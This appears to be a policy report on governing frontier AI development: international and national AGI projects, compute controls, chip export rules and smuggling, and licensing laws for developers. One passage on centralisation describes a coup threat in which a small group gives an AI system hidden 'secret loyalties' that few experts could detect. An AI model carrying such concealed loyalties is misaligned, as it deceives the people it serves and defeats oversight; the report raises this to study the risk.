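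William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has drafted a plan for several governments to build AGI together. His plan, *An international project to develop AGI*, follows the model of Intelsat, an organisation that governments created to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that it could slow down during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. He thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable then.

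The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone, and the other eight founders would together have 15 percent. Decisions such as when to deploy a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. All nine founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds required. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model and a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept such switches, and suggests that each founder could instead have the power to destroy its own chips.

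Countries outside the project would receive a share of its profits as long as they trained no large models without permission. Any country that trained one without permission would lose all AI-related trade. These terms would give outside countries a reason not to race, which they lack under a voluntary agreement.

MacAskill tentatively favoured this plan but later became more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that the organisation does not currently plan to continue most of this research.

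In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, with shareholders from many countries, instead of a state-run project. This would spread the profits widely, but small shareholders would have little power to stop a dangerous decision.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how a single Western project would change racing within the West, racing with China, concentration of power, and the security of model weights (a model's trained parameters).

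**Racing among Western projects.** A single project would have no Western rival, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought expects centralising to help less than it first appears, because regulation could also reduce racing among several projects. Companies also sometimes compete to be safer, by publishing safety research or examining one another's systems. A single project should therefore be compared with several regulated companies. If the risk of catastrophe were 50 percent in an unrestrained race, 20 percent with regulation and 15 percent with a single project, centralising would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, not 35.

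A longer lead over China would let the United States pause for longer before China caught up. A single project could lengthen the lead by pooling computing power, since the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates together had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. But China might centralise too. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the United States would otherwise reach AGI in 24 months and China in 31.

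| | US arrival, months | Chinese arrival, months | US lead, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several US projects | 24 | 31 | 7 |
| One US project, 50% faster | 16 | 31 | 15 |
| Both countries 50% faster | 16 | 21 | 5 |
| US 20% faster, China 50% faster | 20 | 21 | 1 |

If both countries speed up by the same percentage, the American lead, measured in months, gets shorter and AGI arrives sooner. The last row could result from bureaucracy or a loss of innovation in the merged project. Slower American progress would give safety researchers more time, which might still be useful if China were too far behind to exploit the slowdown. Forethought also warns of two political dangers. China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply. And a government that had created the project to beat China might find a pause hard to justify, even with a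 long lead.

A single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several competitors and would probably work more closely with the government. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme possibility that a large enough intelligence explosion would turn the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government.

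Forethought worries particularly about a coup. A small group could give an AI system secret loyalties, hidden tendencies to serve that group's interests, and with only one project, fewer independent experts could detect them. The government could limit the project's power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. But a monopoly, unlike a company that must sell good products to survive competition, would open its models to others only while the policy lasted. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a powerful project from ignoring such rules.

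**Security of model weights.** A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target. If three projects each have a 5 percent yearly risk of theft, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 14 percent. A single project is safer only if its own risk stays below 14 percent despite the extra attacks it attracts. It may also need as many staff and buildings as the three projects together, and a spy could get in through any of them. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has great resources and would try harder.

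Forethought's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that this is very unclear. It would reconsider if the government could secure one project but not several, if regulation couldn't control domestic racing, or if China couldn't speed up much in response. A convincing way to limit a single project's power, or a higher estimate of the danger from AI itself, would also strengthen the case for centralising. Forethought put the chance of doom from misaligned AI at less than 10 percent, but someone who put it at 50 percent could accept more concentration of power in return for a small reduction in that risk.

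The assumption about regulation remains unproven. If regulation achieves no more than the White House accord, which doesn't limit the speed of AI development, a single project looks better by comparison.

Forethought disagrees with people who argue that centralisation is inevitable and that the only choice is therefore how to do it well. High training costs favour a small number of projects but not necessarily one. If AGI brings in $100 billion and costs $40 billion to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government that wants control for security reasons can hire several companies as contractors. It could also stop the leading project from pulling too far ahead by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

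### What oversight loses

A single developer would be easier to inspect, since inspectors could send all their staff to one place and read one set of records. But they would lose the help of competitors looking for one another's faults. Regulators would also have no similar company to compare the project with, so if its managers said a safety test was impossible, no other developer could show that it worked.

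A single project may also follow a single approach to alignment. If two developers use different methods, each with a 70 percent chance of working, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one method works is 91 percent. The second method helps only if people notice the first one's failure before it causes a catastrophe. In practice, the failures are also less independent because developers share training methods. A single project could fund two teams to try different methods, but its leaders could also cancel one to save money or move faster.

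Customers could no longer switch developers. A hospital that distrusted the only developer's model would have to use it anyway or do without advanced AI, and a threat to do without would be hard to believe if every other hospital depended on the model. The developer would lose some sales after an accident, but no competitor could take its place.

A single project would also bring the developer closer to the state. A regulator that orders a private company to stop has no stake in the launch. In a national project, the officials responsible for safety would serve the same government that had promised results, and that government might classify evidence of a failure. An international project could keep some distance, because each country would have a reason to watch the others. But under MacAskill's voting rules, the United States could still decide most questions alone.

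### Merging with competitors or with suppliers

All the effects described so far come from horizontal mergers, which join companies that do the same kind of work, such as two model developers. A vertical merger joins a company with its suppliers or customers, for example a developer with a chipmaker and a cloud company. It leaves the number of developers unchanged but can remove outsiders who could refuse to help a reckless project.

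AI Impacts imagines an industry of five companies. One makes chips, one develops operating systems, one collects data, one trains models and one adapts them for use. None has a competitor, so if one decides that AI has become too dangerous, the others can't replace it. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing to take part in a dangerous project, the chance that at least one refuses is 83 percent. If a single company owns all five stages, the chance of a refusal falls to 30 percent.

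A refusal would slow progress without necessarily stopping it, since the other companies could look for different ways to improve their models. Suppliers may also be less willing to refuse than the example assumes, because they profit from every chip or hour of computing they sell. Still, the argument favours keeping chips, cloud computing and models under separate ownership even if the number of developers falls. AI Impacts points out that antitrust policy usually does the opposite, accepting vertical mergers and treating horizontal ones as a problem. That makes sense when faster progress is clearly good, but not when the aim is to slow a dangerous technology.

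Google already designs its own AI chips, runs a large cloud business and trains frontier models, so it depends less on outside suppliers than Anthropic or OpenAI does. A merger between Google and either of them would reduce both the number of developers and the number that an outside cloud company could refuse to serve.

### Adding a cautious public developer

A government could also try to slow the race by entering it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but so can adding a cautious public developer. They also found that more firms make the race faster and more dangerous, but a developer that puts safety before speed can have the opposite effect. In their model, when one competitor makes a believable commitment to caution, the others slow down too.

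The earlier example, in which a firm valued reaching AGI safely at 200, doom at −300 and a rival's safe success at 0, suggests one reason why. If the rival's AI has a 50 percent chance of causing doom, losing the race is worth −150 to the firm, so it prefers to win as long as its own AI's chance of causing doom is below 70 percent. If the rival is a public project with only a 10 percent chance of doom, losing is worth −30, and the firm prefers to win only if its own risk is below 46 percent. Because losing to the public project is less bad for the firm, it has less reason to cut precautions.

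This works only if the public project has a real chance of winning. Suppose the firm thinks that if it loses, there is a 5 percent chance the winner will be the public project and a 95 percent chance it will be the reckless rival. The limit then falls only from 70 to 69 percent. But a cautious project finds it hard to keep up. If it spends half its resources on safety while private firms spend a fifth of theirs, it needs 60 percent more resources than they have to match their spending on speed.

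Where those resources come from also matters. If the government hires researchers and buys chips that private developers would have used, it divides a limited supply among more competitors, which made the race more dangerous in the original model. A government could avoid this by buying an existing developer and running it more cautiously. Private firms must also believe that the project will stay cautious even after an election or a Chinese breakthrough, because if they expect it to join the race, they will treat it as another rival. In Polborn's earlier model, where the most reckless player determines the danger for everyone, a cautious public developer would make nobody safer unless the reckless player also became more cautious.

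UChicago Harris names Switzerland as a country advancing a similar model. Its public model, Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed, is cautious in some respects. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, the developers publish the training data, code and weights, remove personal information from the data and respect website owners' requests to exclude their material. But the larger version of Apertus has only 70 billion parameters, and the developers compare it with open models of the same size, not with frontier models. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported more than four million downloads in its first year, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. Apertus may be useful to people who want a transparent model, but OpenAI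 and Anthropic have no reason to slow down because of a competitor they don't expect to win.

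## Controlling chips and cloud computing

A government can also supervise the companies that supply AI developers, without changing the number of developers. Fifty developers might all depend on two or three chip designers, one Taiwanese manufacturer and a handful of cloud companies. Even if a regulator can't monitor fifty research programmes, it can require those suppliers to report who is buying and how much, and to stop serving any developer that breaks the rules.

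### Why chips are easier to control than data or code

Data, algorithms and trained models cost almost nothing to copy, but computing power comes from physical machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties of computing power make it easier to govern.

Training a frontier model is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes.

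Computing power is also excludable, meaning a supplier can keep someone from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. A chipmaker can refuse a sale, and a cloud company can close an account.

Computing power can also be measured. The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. For example, 100,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations per second can do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, three times California's legal threshold.

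Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, and other firms cannot quickly replace the few that dominate it.

Sastry and colleagues concluded that governments could use computing power to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer resources towards safer or more useful projects, and to enforce rules. They described possible policies without recommending any, and disagreed widely about which would be desirable.

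### From the sale of a chip to a refused training run

Several of these policies could form a single system with five steps.

1. Chipmakers record who buys each advanced chip, and owners report when they sell or move one. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry. The records have to start at the factories, or they will miss companies that design chips for their own use.
2. Owners of large clusters register them, and inspectors compare the clusters with the sales records. If a company bought 50,000 chips but its registered data centres hold 30,000, it has to explain where the other 20,000 are.
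3. Cloud companies identify their large customers, much as banks do before they open an account. They also need to know who owns each customer. Otherwise a developer could set up ten shell companies and have each rent 900 chips to stay below a limit of 1,000.
4. Cloud companies and developers separately report large training runs. If a developer reports using 100,000 chips for two months, and its cloud company reports 150,000 chips for three months, the developer may have left out more than half of the computing.
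5. Suppliers refuse access when the regulator orders them to, for example because a developer has failed a required safety test. The cloud company closes the account, and chipmakers stop deliveries.

Some enforcement could be built into the chips themselves. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would start a risky training run only if several parties approved it, and limits on chip-to-chip connections that would stop anyone from combining too many chips. They also discuss ways to monitor a cluster's activity without revealing a developer's code or data. They note that some ideas for governing computing power still need fundamental research.

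### What supplier records add with three developers and with fifty

The table compares two ways to supervise a hypothetical industry in which four cloud companies rent out large clusters and a few developers own theirs. The regulator can inspect every developer, or it can inspect the cloud companies and the developers that don't use them.

| Developers | Developers with their own clusters | Inspections of all developers | Inspections through suppliers |
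|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 9 |

With three developers, overseeing them through their suppliers takes more work than visiting them directly, and inspectors learn less. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. Inspectors can still use supplier records to check what the developers report. The records could also support an agreement to slow down. Such an agreement can include more developers if cheating is detected sooner.

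With fifty developers, the records of chip and cloud suppliers may be the only practical way to find out who is training a large model. A regulator with staff for ten full inspections a year could use these records to choose the ten developers with the largest training runs, and to find developers it had never heard of.

This advantage depends on the number of suppliers staying small. If forty smaller cloud companies entered the market, supervising fifty developers through suppliers would take 49 inspections instead of nine. A developer turned away by one cloud company also needs to find only one other that ignores the rules. If each company has a 5 percent chance of ignoring them, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with four companies and 64 percent with twenty.

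### Why the control weakens as training gets cheaper

A limit based on chips or spending covers a capability only while that capability remains expensive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more organisations reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every organisation train a better model for the same money.

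Training costs fall because chips improve and better algorithms need fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Language models may follow a different rate, so the table makes the simpler assumption that a capability costs $1 billion at first and that this cost falls by two-thirds each year.

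| Years later | Cost of the original capability | What a $1 billion model would have cost at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion |

After three years, a firm with $37 million can train a model that only the richest developers could afford at the start. But a leader that still spends $1 billion can now train a model that would have cost $27 billion at the start, so it has moved on to new capabilities. If the leader also raises its budget, as the largest developers have done, its advantage grows.

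Falling costs can therefore increase the number of providers of any particular capability from a few to many, even while the same few companies stay at the frontier. Large developers will usually be the first to create a dangerous capability, so a regulator that monitors the largest clusters gets some warning before the capability spreads. In this example, after about two years and one month, a regulator that tracked only training runs above $100 million would miss new runs that produce the original capability. Lowering the limit to $10 million would keep those runs covered for another two years and one month, but it would also cover many more companies and probably some universities.

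Pilz and colleagues suggest using the warning time to build defences. For example, a leading developer could use its better model to find and stop cyberattacks that weaker models carry out. This won't work for every danger, since even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

Leaders can also lose their advantage if a task has a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. Once the leaders reach it, everyone else can catch up. Some dangerous tools also need little computing. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as many operations to train as the language model GPT-3 from the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. A computing limit high enough to spare ordinary businesses would not cover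 these tools.

### Models that spread without new training

The two effects assume that organisations use only models they train themselves, but open-weight releases let them use models trained by others. If a developer publishes a model's parameters three months after the leaders reach the same capability, other organisations get that capability after three months without paying for training, instead of waiting three years for the training cost to fall to $37 million. Chip controls can delay or stop the original training run, but once the parameters are public, the controls can only limit how many copies people run.

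The United States briefly planned to control the models themselves. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have restricted exports of some advanced models' parameters. It covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, so it would not have stopped open-weight releases. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

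A developer can also shift computing from training a model to running it. A model that uses more computing on each question, for example by trying several solutions and checking them, can outperform a larger model that answers immediately. A developer with a $1 billion budget could spend $100 million on training and $900 million on running the model, and a limit of $500 million per training run would not affect it.

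Running a model is also harder to monitor than training it. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so they usually need to be in one place or have very fast connections. Copies of a finished model can run independently in many data centres, each of which can be too small to attract attention. A regulator can count all the computing that a customer rents, whatever its purpose, but this also covers hospitals and banks that use AI heavily without training any models.

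### Developers that own their supplies

Customer checks are of little use when a cloud company is its own customer. Google's cloud business, for example, would have to report on Google's own researchers. A regulator would need to inspect Google directly, or compare its reports with records from the chip factories and electric utilities that supply it.

Customer checks also give Google a conflict of interest, because it rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Detailed reports on training runs could reveal when Anthropic will release its next model and how large it will be. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive commercial information among the risks of governing computing power. A cloud company could limit this risk by sending the reports straight to the regulator and keeping them from its own AI developers. This safeguard would matter most in an oligopoly, as with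 other exchanges of launch plans.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Sales records don't show where chips go after they are sold. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had long denied that smuggling was happening, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about chips that had reached China despite American export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he told the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

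Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the equipment. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Huang maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through computer makers, data centres and cloud companies.

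AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, this would be about a million H100s, not far below the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the shipments may include other kinds of chip and many companies may share them. But if the true amount is at least half the estimate, smuggling has supplied enough computing power for a frontier developer.

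Chinese developers could also do without smuggled chips, as Meituan did, if China can make enough good chips itself. Export controls give them a reason to switch, since a domestic chip that is half as good is still more useful than an Nvidia chip they can't buy. Sastry and colleagues call this decoupling and warn that controls encourage it. An American regulator that used chips to enforce safety rules would lose that power over every developer that switched.

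Controls on foreign chipmaking machines could slow the switch to Chinese-made chips. These controls could stay effective longer than controls on chips, but they only limit how many chips China can make. They don't give foreign regulators any information about who uses those chips.

### The rules in late 2026

American export controls have changed direction several times. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the agency would refuse to license certain chips for China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) resemble parts of the five-step system. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and buyers had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote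 use.

The earlier controls did not cover remote use, so a Chinese developer could rent restricted chips in another country without importing them. At the December hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

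A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, tries to close the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

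The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of these chips. At the speed in the earlier example, 760 would take about a year to complete 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold. The limit applies to all linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by spreading one training run across small sites. It might still be able to split work among unconnected providers, which would be easier for running a model than for training one.

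Cloud companies must now find out where their large customers are headquartered and who owns them. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. It expected that Chinese developers might train their models at home and run them abroad, which would move training, the most important step, further from American oversight.

Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

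- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and would also address remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

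A server could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. The test can help detect smuggling but not remote access, because it doesn't show who is using the chip.

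The industry has disagreed about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia already has tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. Shortly before the hearing, it announced that foreign customers that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the software.

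The bill would not necessarily require signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post about the March version, objects that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move chips or hide evidence first. Random visits would make this harder. The department would also have up to a year to introduce the requirement.

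These rules sort customers mainly by country, not by how careful they are about safety. A supplier may need a licence to provide a Chinese company with 800 chips, while an American developer can rent a million without a safety test. A safety regulator could also use the records and customer checks, but only if a law also set safety conditions for domestic developers.

### The power to refuse

Whoever controls a chokepoint has great power over everyone who depends on it. A government could cut off a developer because it had criticised officials or competed with a favoured company, and call this a safety measure. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the main risks of governing computing power. Other countries may also see safety controls as a way to hold them back. China objected to the three chip bills when Congress took them up in July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing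 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

One reply is that the chokepoints already give a few companies this power. Nvidia can decide which customers get scarce chips first, and a cloud company can turn away a competitor. A public rule that requires reasons and allows appeals could make such decisions easier to challenge. But this only partly answers the objection, because a government can combine control of chips with the police, the courts and the army.

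To limit these controls, Sastry and colleagues propose that regulators exempt small clusters and computing unrelated to AI, protect private data, and regularly review which chips the rules cover. They also propose restricting computing in advance only when the danger is too great to deal with afterwards. Requiring several parties to approve decisions could also prevent one official or country from acting alone, though it could delay an urgent refusal.

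Divided control of the supply chain also offers some protection, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan each have companies that the others need. That protection is weaker if one country can pressure the rest, as the MATCH Act's 150-day deadline is meant to do.

A regulator could also collect information without having the power to refuse access. Records of chip sales, clusters and large training runs provide most of what it needs to find unknown developers, and are harder to abuse than the power to cut developers off. That power is most dangerous when there are few developers, because the regulator can then decide how many there are. Cutting off one of three would leave customers with a duopoly, while cutting off one of fifty would leave them 49 others.

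## Licences and legal duties for developers

A regulator can use records of chip sales to identify who is training a large model. The law determines whether that developer needs permission and what it must do.

A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a nuclear power plant needs an operating licence. Other laws impose duties without requiring permission. A developer might have to report incidents, admit inspectors and publish a safety framework describing how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, but it can release a model without approval.

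If a review takes six months, requiring a licence delays every model by that long, including the safe ones. Imposing only legal duties avoids this delay, but a dangerous model can be in use for six months before an inspector finds the problem.

A government can also allow releases by default but keep the power to stop them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that three senators were negotiating in September. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a model it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

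On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, called this a de facto licensing regime. It objected that the company had no due process and that Congress had not designed these powers for AI.

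### Whom the laws cover

None of the main laws on frontier AI in Europe or the United States requires a licence. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, the EU AI Act gives developers basic documentation and copyright duties for models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, developers must also evaluate their models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

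California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires anyone who trains a model above its computing threshold to publish basic facts about the model on release. Developers that also meet its $500 million revenue test must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

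A March 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced its original test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets the state's financial regulator write more detailed rules.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Its example law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or planned to in the current one.

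| | Who has the heaviest duties | Status | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of models the EU's AI Office designates | In force | At least 12 |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | In force | Probably 5–8 |
| RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | Starts January 2027 | Probably 5–8 |
| Carnegie proposal | Companies spending over $1 billion on AI research | Not law | 5–10 in the US |

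The European figure comes from Epoch AI's list of developers above that threshold, and the last figure is Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of American frontier developers. The state figures are rougher. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models with public estimates above 10²⁶ operations, all from OpenAI and xAI, and concluded that the state laws would cover only those two companies.

That count is probably too low, because many developers don't disclose how much computing they use. Even SpaceXAI, which has the fewest chips of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates, could complete 10²⁶ operations in less than five days at 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip. All five can therefore cross the threshold, and all have enough revenue to qualify when their affiliates are included. Amazon and one or two large Chinese companies may also qualify.

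Congress could still replace the state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July, the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with duties that depend on a developer's size. One supporter said it focused on "the handful of companies" at the forefront (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But by September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but its negotiators had not published a text. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order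 can't repeal them.

### Computing, revenue or research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the amount of computation used to train a model has become a poor sign of its danger, partly because developers can shift computing from training to answering questions. OpenAI did this with o1 in September 2024. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A developer could also combine dozens of small models, each below the threshold, into one powerful system.

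Training computation is also hard to define. A law has to specify whether to count the work lost when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether to count the computation an older model used to write training data for the new one. Each answer gives developers a way to stay just below the limit.

A law that covers the whole company can address dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as a spy stealing an unpublished training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

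A spending test would also cover a start-up that raised $3 billion and spent $2 billion a year on research but had no revenue. It would have the heaviest duties under the Carnegie proposal, but not under SB 53, because of its lack of revenue. A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious in such a small industry, and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one.

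Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal works less well if dangerous capabilities spread. A company that spends $300 million a year could publish a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, and the proposed law wouldn't cover the company. They acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. SB 53 has the same weakness, and its opening findings state that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law. The EU's AI Office can act sooner because it can designate a model below the threshold.

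### The cost of judging each model

A regulator can ask for a safety case, an argument with evidence that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. It can also write fixed rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run.

Suppose a thorough review of one safety case takes five specialists a full year, and each developer releases four major models a year. The regulator then needs 20 specialists for each developer. Under fixed rules, it might need 30 specialists to keep the rules up to date, plus one for each developer to check compliance.

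| Developers | Specialists for safety cases | Specialists for fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 35 |
| 10 | 200 | 40 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 80 |

The Great American AI Act would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. If each specialist cost $500,000, including computing, that would pay for 200, enough to review safety cases from ten developers but not from fifty.

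Fixed rules take fewer resources to apply than individual reviews, even with five developers, but they can only cover dangers that someone has foreseen. A rule from early 2024 based on training computation would have missed the improvement that o1 gained from longer reasoning, while a specialist reviewing o1 could have asked about it. The flexibility of individual reviews is more useful while researchers still disagree about what makes a model dangerous. With fifty developers, a regulator could apply fixed rules to all of them and save full reviews for the few most capable models.

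### Comparing one developer with another

A developer knows much more about its models than a regulator does. If the developer says a safety test would take six months, the regulator may have no way to tell whether that's true.

Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) offered a solution to a similar problem with local monopolies. If a regulator lets an electricity company charge whatever its power costs to produce, the company gains nothing by cutting costs. Under Shleifer's scheme, each company may charge only the average cost of similar companies elsewhere. If that average is 10 cents per unit, a company that cuts its cost to 8 cents keeps 2 cents on every unit, while one whose cost rises to 12 cents loses 2 cents.

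AI regulators could compare safety work in the same way. If four developers finish a test in two weeks, a fifth can't plausibly claim to need six months. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Those three companies' tests make it harder for the other four to argue that such testing isn't feasible.

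A regulator can check a developer's claim that a safety measure is impractical by looking for another developer that has shown it to be practical. This method fails when there is only one developer and works better as the number grows. If each developer independently has a 30 percent chance of showing that the measure is practical, the regulator has a 30 percent chance of finding a counterexample in a market of two developers and a 76 percent chance in a market of five.

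These figures assume that developers act independently. If two developers agree to call a measure impractical, or copy each other, the second gives regulators no new information. Shleifer recognised that companies could defeat the scheme by colluding, which is easier when there are few of them. A joint standards body like the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could help developers adopt good methods, but it could also leave regulators with fewer methods to compare.

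Developers also differ in ways that make comparisons unfair. One may publish its models' parameters, while another only rents access. Shleifer suggested adjusting for such differences statistically, but that requires many companies. With three developers and two relevant differences between them, a standard linear adjustment can attribute every gap in their results to those differences, even if one developer is careless.

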